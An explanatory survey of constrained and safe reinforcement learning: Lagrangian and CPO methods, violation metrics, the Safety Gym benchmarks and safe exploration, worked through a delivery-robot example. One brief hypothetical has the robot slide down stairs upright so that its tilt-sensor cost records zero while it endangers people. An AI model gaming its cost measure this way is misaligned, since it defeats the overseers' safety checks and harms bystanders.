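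The researchers compared Sauté with methods that limit only the average cost, mostly on simulated mechanical systems such as a pendulum that must swing up without lingering at certain angles. They trained each agent five times and tested it on 100 runs after each training. On the pendulum, the Sauté agents stayed within budget on every run, while the agents trained to meet an average exceeded it on some. On a double pendulum, the average-limited agents met their limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, much as the delivery robot could use its second depot's allowance on the stairs.

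When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state on the double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused and did markedly worse at the task. This supports the argument that the right action depends on the budget. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but such runs became more common again at 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems in training.

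"Probability 1" describes the ideal problem, and a trained network may fall short of it. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with Sauté. The method does nothing to prevent violations while the agent is learning, and the set of states grows with each added constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the general approach to tasks with no end.

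The agent is also allowed to use its whole budget. If the company gave the delivery robot a budget of one fall over its working life, the robot could take the stairs every day until it fell, then use the long route from then on, and still stay within its budget.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method works with a limit on the average. It turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. For a policy π and a penalty λ ≥ 0, called the *multiplier*, it uses the expression

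L(π, λ) = E(R) − λ(E(C) − d)

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize L. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If a policy is within the limit, the lowest value of L is E(R), reached at λ = 0. The algorithm is therefore looking for the policy with the highest E(R) among those within the limit.

On the staircase, λ is the number of points the robot loses for a fall. Training proceeds as follows:

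1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the robot to maximise its return minus λ for each fall.
3. Estimate the expected cost of the resulting policy from its trips.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(E(C) − d)), where η is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

The penalty λ rises when the robot falls more often than the limit allows and drops when it falls less often. With η = 1,000, a round on the stairs raises λ by 1,000 × (0.0394 − 0.01) = 29.4, and a round on the long route lowers it by 10. In the first five rounds, λ is 0, 29.4, 58.8, 88.2 and 117.6, and the robot takes the stairs each time. In the sixth round, λ reaches 147.0 and the robot switches to the long route. λ then drops to 137.0, where the robot stays on the long route, and to 127.0, where it returns to the stairs.

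Training never settles on one policy because the two routes break even at the penalty of about 134 points per fall found earlier (5.27/0.0394). With any lower penalty, the robot takes the stairs on every trip, and with any higher one it never does. In the long run, the increases and decreases in λ balance when the robot uses the stairs in 25.4% of rounds. This is exactly the share in the best policy, but no single round produces that policy. If the company stops training in round eight, it gets a robot that falls on 39 trips per thousand, and if it stops in round nine, it gets one that always takes the long route.

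A better search for λ would not help. At the exact break-even value, the largest possible value of L is 11.34, which is also the best return under the constraint. Altman proves in a separate paper on the Lagrangian approach that these two numbers are equal under suitable conditions, and when they are, there is no *duality gap*. But at that value of λ, L is 11.34 for every p between 0 and 1, so the correct penalty is enough to find the best policy's return but not the policy itself. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability, every strategy breaks even, but only an equally random one is safe if the opponent starts to adapt.

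Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the same problem also arises without staircases. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. From a region, it can stay put or move to the corridor. From the corridor, it must enter one of the regions. The robot can meet both requirements by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose its move. Suppose instead that it earns 1 point per step in the corridor and a fixed number of points per step in each region. If it earns less in both regions than in the corridor, it keeps leaving them and cannot spend a third of its time in each. If it earns the most in one region, it stays there permanently. If it earns the same in all three places, every policy is optimal, including staying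 in one region forever.

One remedy is to keep the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each trip. For the delivery robot, this gives the right mixture. With neural networks, it means storing every version, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make λ an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. Each time the agent exceeds its cost limit, λ rises and the agent becomes more careful, so λ keeps a record of past costs. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1, and a small enough η brings the expected return as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

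Their simulations also show a weakness in common versions of the Lagrangian method, which change the policy gradually instead of retraining it fully each round. In the two-region task, the policy switched about 8,000 training runs after λ passed the break-even value. During this delay, λ overshoots, so the violations last longer.

### Limits compared with penalties

The Lagrangian method penalises falls, but Ray and colleagues argue against putting a fixed penalty in the reward from the start, because nobody can work out and check the right trade-off before running the algorithm. The staircase example supports a stronger version of their argument. For a limit of ten falls per thousand trips, even a designer who knows every probability cannot find a fixed penalty that singles out the best policy. The robot takes the stairs on every trip if the penalty is 133 and on none if it is 135.

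A designer who only wants a feasible policy has an easier task, since any penalty above 134 works. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves more generally that, once the state includes the running cost, a large enough penalty on episodes that exceed the limit makes every optimal policy feasible. The robot gives up 1.34 points per trip under this simpler approach. Ray and colleagues warn that the loss can be much larger in harder problems, because an agent that faces a severe penalty may fail to learn anything.

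A penalty that works can stop working when something unrelated to safety changes. Suppose the company fixes the penalty at 150 points and the robot always takes the long route. Building work then lengthens that route from 10 steps to 15. Before the penalty, taking the stairs now earns 10.27 points more than the long route, so the break-even penalty rises to about 261. After retraining, the robot takes the stairs on every trip and falls 39 times per thousand. With a limit of 0.01 falls per trip, the robot still falls 10 times per thousand under the best policy, because neither the risk on the stairs nor the limit has changed. The Lagrangian method has to find a new λ, but the company doesn't have to revise its safety requirement.

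Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing the cost further has no practical use, and a cost limit marks that point. This is convenient if the cost allowed by the limit really is harmless. But on the staircase, the best constrained policy uses the entire allowance of ten falls per thousand, because avoiding more falls would lower its return. A designer who wants fewer falls has to lower d or keep some penalty in addition to the limit.

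They also claim that a fixed penalty, even one that leads to a safe final policy, does not express a requirement to be safe during training. A constraint can express that requirement, but the Lagrangian method does not enforce it. In the first five rounds of training, the delivery robot falls at nearly four times the permitted rate. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not provide a way to explore using only those policies.

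A sceptic can reply that a constraint is still part of the objective. The agent maximises L much as it would any other score, and its only information about safety comes from the cost function and the limit.

The reply is wrong in a narrow sense. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards for states and actions cannot, in general, express a class of goals that includes constrained problems. The delivery robot's random choice is a small example. This result bears on the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) works out the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

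In a broader sense, the reply is right, as Sauté RL illustrates. Once the remaining budget is part of the state, a limit on every episode becomes an ordinary reward with a large penalty for exceeding the limit. Keeping cost and reward separate helps the people who write the requirement, because they can compare a limit such as ten falls per thousand trips with an accident log. But the separation doesn't give the agent a separate motive, and it still does whatever scores best under the combined rules.

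Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", since somebody still has to specify the costs and could get them wrong. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture, without testing it, that a list of prohibitions is easier to learn and reuse than a complete reward, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

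Suppose the delivery robot's cost function uses a tilt sensor to detect falls, and the robot finds a way to slide down the stairs upright. It gets the shorter trip at a recorded cost of zero, even if it hurts people below. Lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 would not discourage the slide, and neither would a penalty of 150 points for each recorded fall.

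## Safety during learning and safety of the final policy

Lagrangian training can break the delivery robot's cost limit for several rounds and still end with a robot that never falls. Whether such training is safe depends on which policies the limit applies to. Suppose that training lasts K episodes, that πₖ is the policy the robot follows in episode k, and that π̂ is the final policy, which the company deploys. Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of an episode under π. A designer can require either or both of the following:

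- *safety during learning*: J_C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K;
- *safety of the final policy*: J_C(π̂) ≤ d.

If the company deploys its last trained policy in the same building, safety during learning guarantees that the final policy is safe, because π̂ is one of the πₖ. The guarantee fails if the company deploys a different policy or the conditions change.

### The four combinations

With a limit of ten falls per thousand trips, the delivery robot can illustrate every combination.

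| | Final policy within the limit | Final policy over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Every training policy within the limit** | The robot takes the long route from start to finish | The robot learns from stored data that happen to contain no falls, or loses its overseer at deployment |
| **Some training policies over the limit** | The company stops Lagrangian training in round nine | The robot maximises return and ignores falls |

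Both robots in the bottom row break the limit during training, but the Lagrangian one is back on the long route by round nine.

Learning from stored data, or *offline* reinforcement learning, involves no new interaction with the environment, so the training itself cannot hurt anyone. The result can still be unsafe. Suppose the company has records of a thousand trips by a human operator, who used the stairs on only ten of them. Like the evaluator who watches recordings of ten short trips, the robot will probably find no falls in them. It will then rate the stairs as free of cost and take them on every trip. (Somebody also had to take the risk of collecting the records, although that risk doesn't appear in any measure of the training.)

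An overseer can also make training safe without making the robot safe. Suppose a person walks beside the robot with a remote control and steers it onto the long route whenever it turns towards the stairs. The robot gets a reward of 10 whichever way it turns, so it doesn't learn to prefer the long route. If it chooses at random between the two, it will take the stairs on half of its trips once the person leaves, and fall about 20 times per thousand trips. An automatic *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces those it cannot certify as safe. Removing the filter at deployment creates the same problem. The company can keep the filter, or give the robot a small penalty for every correction so that it learns to turn the right way by itself.

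Accidents during training harm nobody if they happen in a simulator, so the Lagrangian robot can fall down simulated stairs any number of times. But the safety of the final policy then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator puts the risk on the stairs at 0.1% per step instead of the true 1%, taking the stairs on every trip appears to cause 4 falls per thousand trips, well within the limit, but the real robot falls 39 times. Ray and colleagues note that most successes of reinforcement learning have relied on simulators. They expect training to move into the real world for problems that involve people or very complex systems, because those are hard to simulate.

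Even without any of these arrangements, the policy an agent follows in training may differ from the one it returns. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyzes the two separately. In episode k, its agent acts at random with probability εₖ and otherwise follows the policy it would return. The paper proves that the extra random actions add at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of the εₖ to the total violation over training. If the delivery robot is limited to one fall per thousand trips and ε is 0.1, a robot that prefers the long route exceeds the limit while it explores, falling about twice per thousand trips, but never falls afterwards.

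### Measuring harm during training

The safety of the final policy is fairly easy to measure, since a tester can run the policy many times and average the cost. During training the policy keeps changing, and researchers have summarised the harm in several ways. Some early researchers compared graphs of cost over time and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state.

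Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. If an episode lasts T steps, the average training episode is within the limit exactly when

cost rate × T ≤ d

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, the cost rate must be at most 0.025 per step. Researchers can use this rate to compare training runs of different lengths, though high costs early in training affect it less in a very long run.

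Theoretical papers usually add up the amount by which each policy exceeds the limit:

cumulative violation = Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

Both measures let a cautious episode make up for a dangerous one. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's cost alternates between 30 and 20. The violations are +5 and −5 in turn, so over any even number of episodes they sum to zero, although half of the episodes broke the limit. Researchers call this *error cancellation*. A stricter measure replaces each negative term with zero:

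strong violation = Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

The table compares three possible training runs of 1,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step.

| Cost per episode | Unsafe steps | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Episodes over the limit | Strong violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 25 | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 20 in turn | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
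| 70 for 100 episodes, then 20 | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 100 | 4,500 |

All three runs have the same number of unsafe steps, cost rate and cumulative violation. The run with the bad start has fewer episodes over the limit than the alternating run but a larger strong violation, so even among the stricter measures, the choice of measure determines which of the two counts as worse.

Cancellation is not always a defect. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every cost, not just the excess over the limit, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If each unsafe step has the same small chance of injuring someone, the three runs injure the same number of people on average. They concede that a run with large swings is less desirable than a steady one with the same cost rate. The limit matters more when it marks a real threshold, such as the highest dose the body tolerates or the edge of a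 track. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall and then drives too cautiously in the next episode, which does not undo the crash.

### Stopping violations from cancelling

Under the Lagrangian method, rounds below the cost limit tend to cancel rounds above it because of how the method updates the penalty λ. Each round adds η(J_C − d) to λ, so as long as λ never has to be cut off at zero, the cumulative violation is λ/η. The delivery robot's penalty never rises above about 163, and η is 1,000, so its cumulative violation never exceeds about 0.163, however long training lasts. But the robot still uses the stairs in a quarter of all rounds, and each of those rounds exceeds the limit by 0.0294. After 10,000 rounds, the strong violation is about 75 and still growing at the same rate.

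In theoretical work, a method "learns" in the relevant sense if its total errors grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average error per episode shrinks towards zero. The total shortfall in return, compared with the best feasible policy, is the *regret*. Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether methods like the Lagrangian one could meet this standard without cancellation, for both the regret and the violation. Müller and colleagues proved that an efficient version can. They add two terms to the Lagrangian expression:

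L(π, λ) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2)

Here H(π) is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how random its choices are, and τ is a small positive number. The swings shrink because the entropy term rewards the agent for mixing its actions and the term in λ pulls the penalty gently towards zero.

The entropy term alone is enough to settle the delivery robot. With τ = 1, the best response to a penalty λ is to take the stairs with probability

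p = 1/(1 + exp(0.0394λ − 5.27))

so the robot shifts gradually from one route to the other as λ rises, where before it switched all at once. If its estimates are exact, λ climbs to about 161 and stays there, and p settles at 0.254, the share in the best constrained policy. The robot is over the limit in every round on the way, but by the twentieth round the excess is less than one fall per ten thousand trips. The strong violation levels off at about 0.16, where the undamped method reached 75 and kept going.

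In an unknown environment, the guarantee is much weaker. Müller and colleagues show that, over K episodes, the strong violation, which doesn't let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, grows no faster than about K^0.93. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks at least as fast as about K^−0.07, so halving it could take some 20,000 times as many episodes. The standard Lagrangian method has a bound of about K^0.5, but that bound lets errors in different episodes cancel, so the method could be unsafe in half of its episodes forever. The bound from Müller and colleagues implies that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size eventually goes to zero.

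Their simulations suggest that the bound is pessimistic. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with the constraint, since otherwise the agent could easily satisfy both. The standard method kept swinging past the limit for as long as they ran it, while the damped version's swings died away. A larger step size made the standard method swing faster but not less widely. Under a measure that lets errors cancel, however, the standard method scored better than the damped one. The researchers also tuned the settings for their graphs by experiment. With the settings from the proof, the benefit of damping takes many episodes to appear.

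The slow rate was partly the price of efficient computation. A year earlier, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had proved a bound of about K^0.5 without cancellation, but for an algorithm that is much more expensive to run. Later papers have improved on the 0.93 or relaxed its assumptions:

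- *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) drops the usual assumption that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. Its strong violation still grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided that the costs come from a fixed distribution.
- *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) aims for a limit slightly stricter than the real one and lets the margin shrink over time. For long enough training, the strong violation hardly grows at all, and the regret grows like T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes.
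- *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) lets only positive estimated violations add to the penalty, so a cautious episode earns no credit. Used alone, this rule would leave the delivery robot's λ at 147 and the robot on the long route for good, earning 10 instead of 11.34. The paper combines it with other changes and bounds the regret as well.

Strong violation comes from swings and also from the limits an agent breaks while it is still learning. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measures violation without cancellation in simulations of a quadrotor drone and a building. On the drone, the older methods took about 10,000 episodes to settle and incurred more than half of their violation in that time. The paper's new method settled within 1,000 episodes.

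### Constrained Policy Optimization

Another approach tries to keep every update within the limit from the start. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) described CPO as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee that each iteration nearly satisfies the constraints. CPO works on neural-network policies with thousands of parameters.

CPO builds on *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a standard method without constraints that changes the policy only a little at a time. The size of a change is the average difference D between the old and new action probabilities, and D must not exceed a small number δ. Within that region, data from the old policy give a fair estimate of how the new one will behave. CPO uses the same data to estimate cost. From a policy πₖ, it looks for the π that maximises the estimated return subject to

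J_C(πₖ) + E(A_C)/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

A_C is the *cost advantage* of an action, meaning how much more cost the action leads to than πₖ incurs on average from the same state. In practice, each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to the network's parameters would affect return and cost.
2. If some change within the trust region appears to meet the limit, choose the one with the highest estimated return.
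3. If none does, ignore the return and choose the change that reduces cost fastest.
4. Shrink the change, if necessary, until the data suggest that it meets the conditions.

CPO also computes a penalty multiplier, but does so from scratch at every update. The Lagrangian method carries λ over from round to round and corrects it after the policy has violated the cost constraint. This difference is the main reason to expect CPO to be safer during training.

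Early experiments supported this. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the first two to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, the ant kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose sharply because λ could not increase fast enough to offset the ant's new ability to break the rule. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

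The guarantee behind CPO is much looser than these results. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy satisfies

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound excludes nothing. It also applies to the exact update, and the four practical steps only approximate that. To compensate, the researchers added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state. Most of their graphs of cost against the limit include this margin.

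### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues published a harder test in November 2019. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments with constraints, one for every combination of three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. The tasks are to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a goal. Depending on the environment, the robot must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. (Nine further environments have no constraints and serve to check whether an agent can do the task at all.)

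The benchmark uses three metrics: the final policy's return, the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, and the cost rate over all of training. An agent whose final policy exceeds the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their returns. The researchers set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 and trained each method with three random seeds per environment. They divided each result by the corresponding figure for PPO, a popular algorithm without constraints, and averaged over all 18 environments.

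| Method | Return | Violation by the final policy | Cost rate in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept most of the return, but its excess over the cost limit averaged 59% of PPO's. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit and also had much lower cost rates during training, where CPO should have had the advantage. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 result and attribute the difference to CPO's approximation errors in harder environments. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. However, the 2019 version of CPO left out the learned safety margin, which had made up for almost all of its approximation error in 2017. Ray and colleagues also tuned every method by hand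 and warn that the results may not be the best each method can achieve.

The Lagrangian methods were safer but achieved much lower returns. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021, so it stayed near the limit but did not accomplish the task. CPO's violation with the same robot was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignores the limit. A normalised cost rate of 0.245 does not establish that training was safe, because it only compares the method with PPO. According to Ray and colleagues, methods of this type face a basic obstacle. They learn only from fresh experience and keep no record of the past, so they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

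### Safety Gymnasium and a limit of zero

Other researchers now maintain Safety Gymnasium, an extended version of the benchmark. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) used it in *SB-TRPO* to compare their method with ten others under a cost limit of zero. They argue that a limit of 25 makes no sense if any cost represents a catastrophe.

A limit of zero causes different problems for different older methods. Costs are never negative, so J_C − 0 is never negative either, and a Lagrangian penalty can only rise. If the penalty starts low, the agent may learn unsafe habits, and if it rises too far, it cannot come back down. CPO rarely finds a policy that meets the limit, so most of its updates reduce cost without regard to return. Suppose a robot can earn a reward only in a room where one action is harmful and another is safe. The quickest way to reduce cost may be to stop entering the room, even though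 the robot could enter and act safely. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which CPO never learns to enter the room more often than it did at the start.

SB-TRPO (safety-biased TRPO) requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, with β set to 0.75 in the main experiments. The rest of the update can improve the return. With β = 1, the idealised method becomes CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for β below 1, the idealised method converges in a finite environment to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost.

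The table gives results for three of their seven tasks, averaged over five seeds. "Clean" is the share of episodes with no violations. CUP, another recent method, projects each update back towards the limit.

| Method | Car Circle: return | Clean | Point Goal: return | Clean | Car Goal: return | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% | 2.1 | 66% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% | 2.6 | 45% |
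| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.11 | 79% | 0.29 | 75% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% | −0.89 | 82% |
| CUP | 9.6 | 75% | 7.2 | 15% | 6.1 | 15% |

In 2019, CPO earned a high return but broke the limit of 25. When the limit is zero, it is among the safest methods but barely does the task. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise, but about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks still contain a violation, and the requirement is none. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment. Relaxing the limit to 15 did not solve the other methods' problems. On the easier tasks, they became less safe without earning much more.

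Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. This is sensible for a competent agent, but if an agent's returns are negative, counting its unsafe episodes as zero raises its score. CPO's score on Point Goal, for example, improves from −1.5 to −1.3.

None of these figures measures safety during learning. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and explicitly leave safe exploration aside. They report results from only the last 50 episodes of training, after 20 million steps, which leaves out the mistakes the agent made earlier. They also do not report the cost rate, one of the three metrics Ray and colleagues used.

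### Which methods claim safety during training

Wachi and colleagues list representative methods for each of their seven ways of writing the constraint, and note whether each method has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, or both. The table shows the counts of their entries.

| What the designer limits | Both | After convergence only | In training only | Neither |
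| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total cost, learning by interaction | 1 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Expected total cost, learning from stored data | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of any unsafe step | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost of every episode | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of every step, fixed limit | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
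| Cost of every step, changing limit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and both Lagrangian methods from Safety Gym are among the twelve with neither guarantee, despite CPO's original claim. Wachi and colleagues credit them with no proof, which doesn't mean they always fail. The three methods with a guarantee only during training all learn from stored data, and the guarantee holds simply because the agent does not act while it learns.

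Safety guarantees during training are common for methods that enforce a limit at each step and rare for methods that limit a total across steps. The popular software libraries mostly implement the second kind. Wachi and colleagues call these libraries the easiest way to start, but an engineer who starts with one will usually get a method with no safety guarantee during training.

Müller and colleagues observe that no method can provide such a guarantee in an unknown environment without further assumptions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an agent that starts with one policy it knows to be strictly within the limits. With high probability, every policy the agent executes then stays within them, even if it has to estimate the starting policy's expected cost. Without such a policy, the agent incurs some violation while finding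 one, but the total stays below a constant however long training continues. The limits apply to expected cost, so the guarantee does not rule out accidents. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest that the starting policy could be a conservative rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps strictly to the speed limit.

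## Exploring safely when costs are known and dynamics are not

An agent that starts with a safe policy must try other policies to improve, and to do this safely it must establish that each new policy is within the cost limit before following it. If the designer supplies the cost function, the agent can simulate the new policy in a model of the dynamics and add up the cost. The model will be wrong in places, so the agent also needs a bound on the model's error.

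Most methods that guarantee safety during learning in this setting use some version of the same scheme:

1. Start with at least one policy that the designer knows to be safe.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to the data collected so far, with error bounds. Call the set of all models within those bounds F, the *plausible models*.
3. For each candidate policy, find the highest expected cost it could have under any plausible model, and keep the policy only if that cost is within the limit.
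4. Among the policies that remain, choose one that would be informative or might earn a high return.
5. Follow it, add the new data, and go back to step 2.

The policies that pass step 3 make up the safe set:

S = {π : max over f in F of J_C(π, f) ≤ d}

The agent is pessimistic about safety in step 3 and usually optimistic about the value of exploring in step 4. If the true dynamics are in F, every policy in S is safe. New data shrink F, which lowers the highest plausible costs and lets more policies into S.

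### One round with numbers

Suppose the building has polished stone floors on which the delivery robot slips on 1% of its steps. A slip on the long route is harmless, but every slip beside the stairs causes a fall. The robot knows that all the stone is equally slippery, but not how slippery. The company permits at most a 5% chance of a fall on any trip and doesn't allow the robot to choose between the routes at random.

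The long route is safe whatever the slip rate, so the robot starts there. If a share q of its first n steps ended in a slip, an approximate 95% upper bound on the true slip rate is

q + 1.645 √(q(1 − q)/n)

The short route has four steps beside the stairs. With a slip rate of u per step, the chance of a fall on that route is 1 − (1 − u)⁴.

| Long trips so far | Steps | Slips | Highest plausible slip rate | Highest plausible chance of a fall on the stairs | Stairs allowed? |
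| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 2.64% | 10.1% | No |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.52% | 5.93% | No |
| 400 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.26% | 4.94% | Yes |

After 400 trips, the short route enters the safe set, although the robot has never been near the stairs. Even at the highest plausible slip rate, the short route's return is 15.09, compared with 10 for the long route, so the robot switches at once.

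A robot that knew the slip rate would have used the stairs from the first day. To learn the rate safely, this robot gave up 5.27 points per trip for 400 trips, or about 2,100 points. The loss depends heavily on how close the true risk is to the limit. The true chance of a fall is 3.94%, and if the company permitted only 4%, the robot would need about 114,000 long trips before its upper bound dropped far enough.

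The choice in step 4 also affects what the robot learns. Suppose the long route has two lanes of equal length, one carpeted and one of bare stone, and the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either. If it settles on the carpeted lane, it learns nothing about stone, and the stairs stay forbidden. A robot that looks for informative policies takes the stone lane.

The 95% bound in this example is a simplification, because it can fail each time the robot checks it and the chance of at least one failure grows over hundreds of checks. Published methods use wider bounds that hold at every update at once.

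### Planning a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel apply the scheme to returnability. The designer specifies a home state and a safety level δ, but no cost function. The agent's belief is a probability for each possible version of the dynamics and rewards. This belief must link different places, so that the agent can learn something about the next patch of ground from the one it has seen, before stepping onto it.

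Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans in a single model that averages the possible dynamics, but pays a penalty wherever the possibilities disagree:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

Here P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ under one version of the dynamics, and p(s′) is the average of P(s′) over the belief. σ is zero if all versions agree and negative otherwise. The resulting figure is never higher than the true chance of getting home.

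At every step, the agent first uses this lower bound on the chance of success to find the best way home from each state. It then looks for the outbound policy with the highest total of reward and exploration bonus among those whose chance of a safe return, by the same kind of bound, is at least δ. The bonus can come from an existing method such as R-max, which adds the largest possible reward to any transition that the agent does not yet know well. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again.

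One of their test worlds, a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5 where some moves between heights are irreversible, shows how the penalty works. If the agent goes east from the start, its way back crosses an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would block the path. The true chance of getting home is therefore 0.8. If a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, the averaged model assumes that each new attempt has another 0.8 chance of success. The chance v of getting home then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1. The penalty is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.32. Adding it gives v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, so v falls to 0.6, below the true 0.8.

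This agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's results. Their agent did not go east at δ = 1, despite much larger bonuses there, but did at δ = 0.6 or below. They note that the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two. At δ = 0.7, the agent would therefore avoid a move that meets the requirement.

In another grid world, the safe explorer uncovered the whole map, while an adapted version of R-max got stuck partway. In a third, the safe explorer first judged a move unsafe because it could see no way back, then judged it safe after seeing more of the map.

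Moldovan and Abbeel explored grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. They describe the computation as almost as efficient as planning with known dynamics, except that the agent repeats it after every step.

*DOPE* (Bura and colleagues, 2022), short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", is a later method for finite problems that uses a cost function. The agent starts with a safe baseline policy and estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action led to each state. It uses optimistic estimates of the dynamics, adds an exploration bonus to the reward, and applies a stricter cost limit where its counts are low. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the real limit in every training episode.

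Vignola and colleagues note that methods for finite problems have strong guarantees but scale poorly to continuous problems. In one of their experiments, 45 numbers describe a model car's situation. Dividing each number into only ten levels would give 10⁴⁵ states, and a method for finite problems would need separate counts for each state.

### Certifying a region by stability

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) takes an approach from control engineering that works with continuous states. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a height that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If a controller lowers the height at every step from anywhere inside a basin, the system can never leave that basin.

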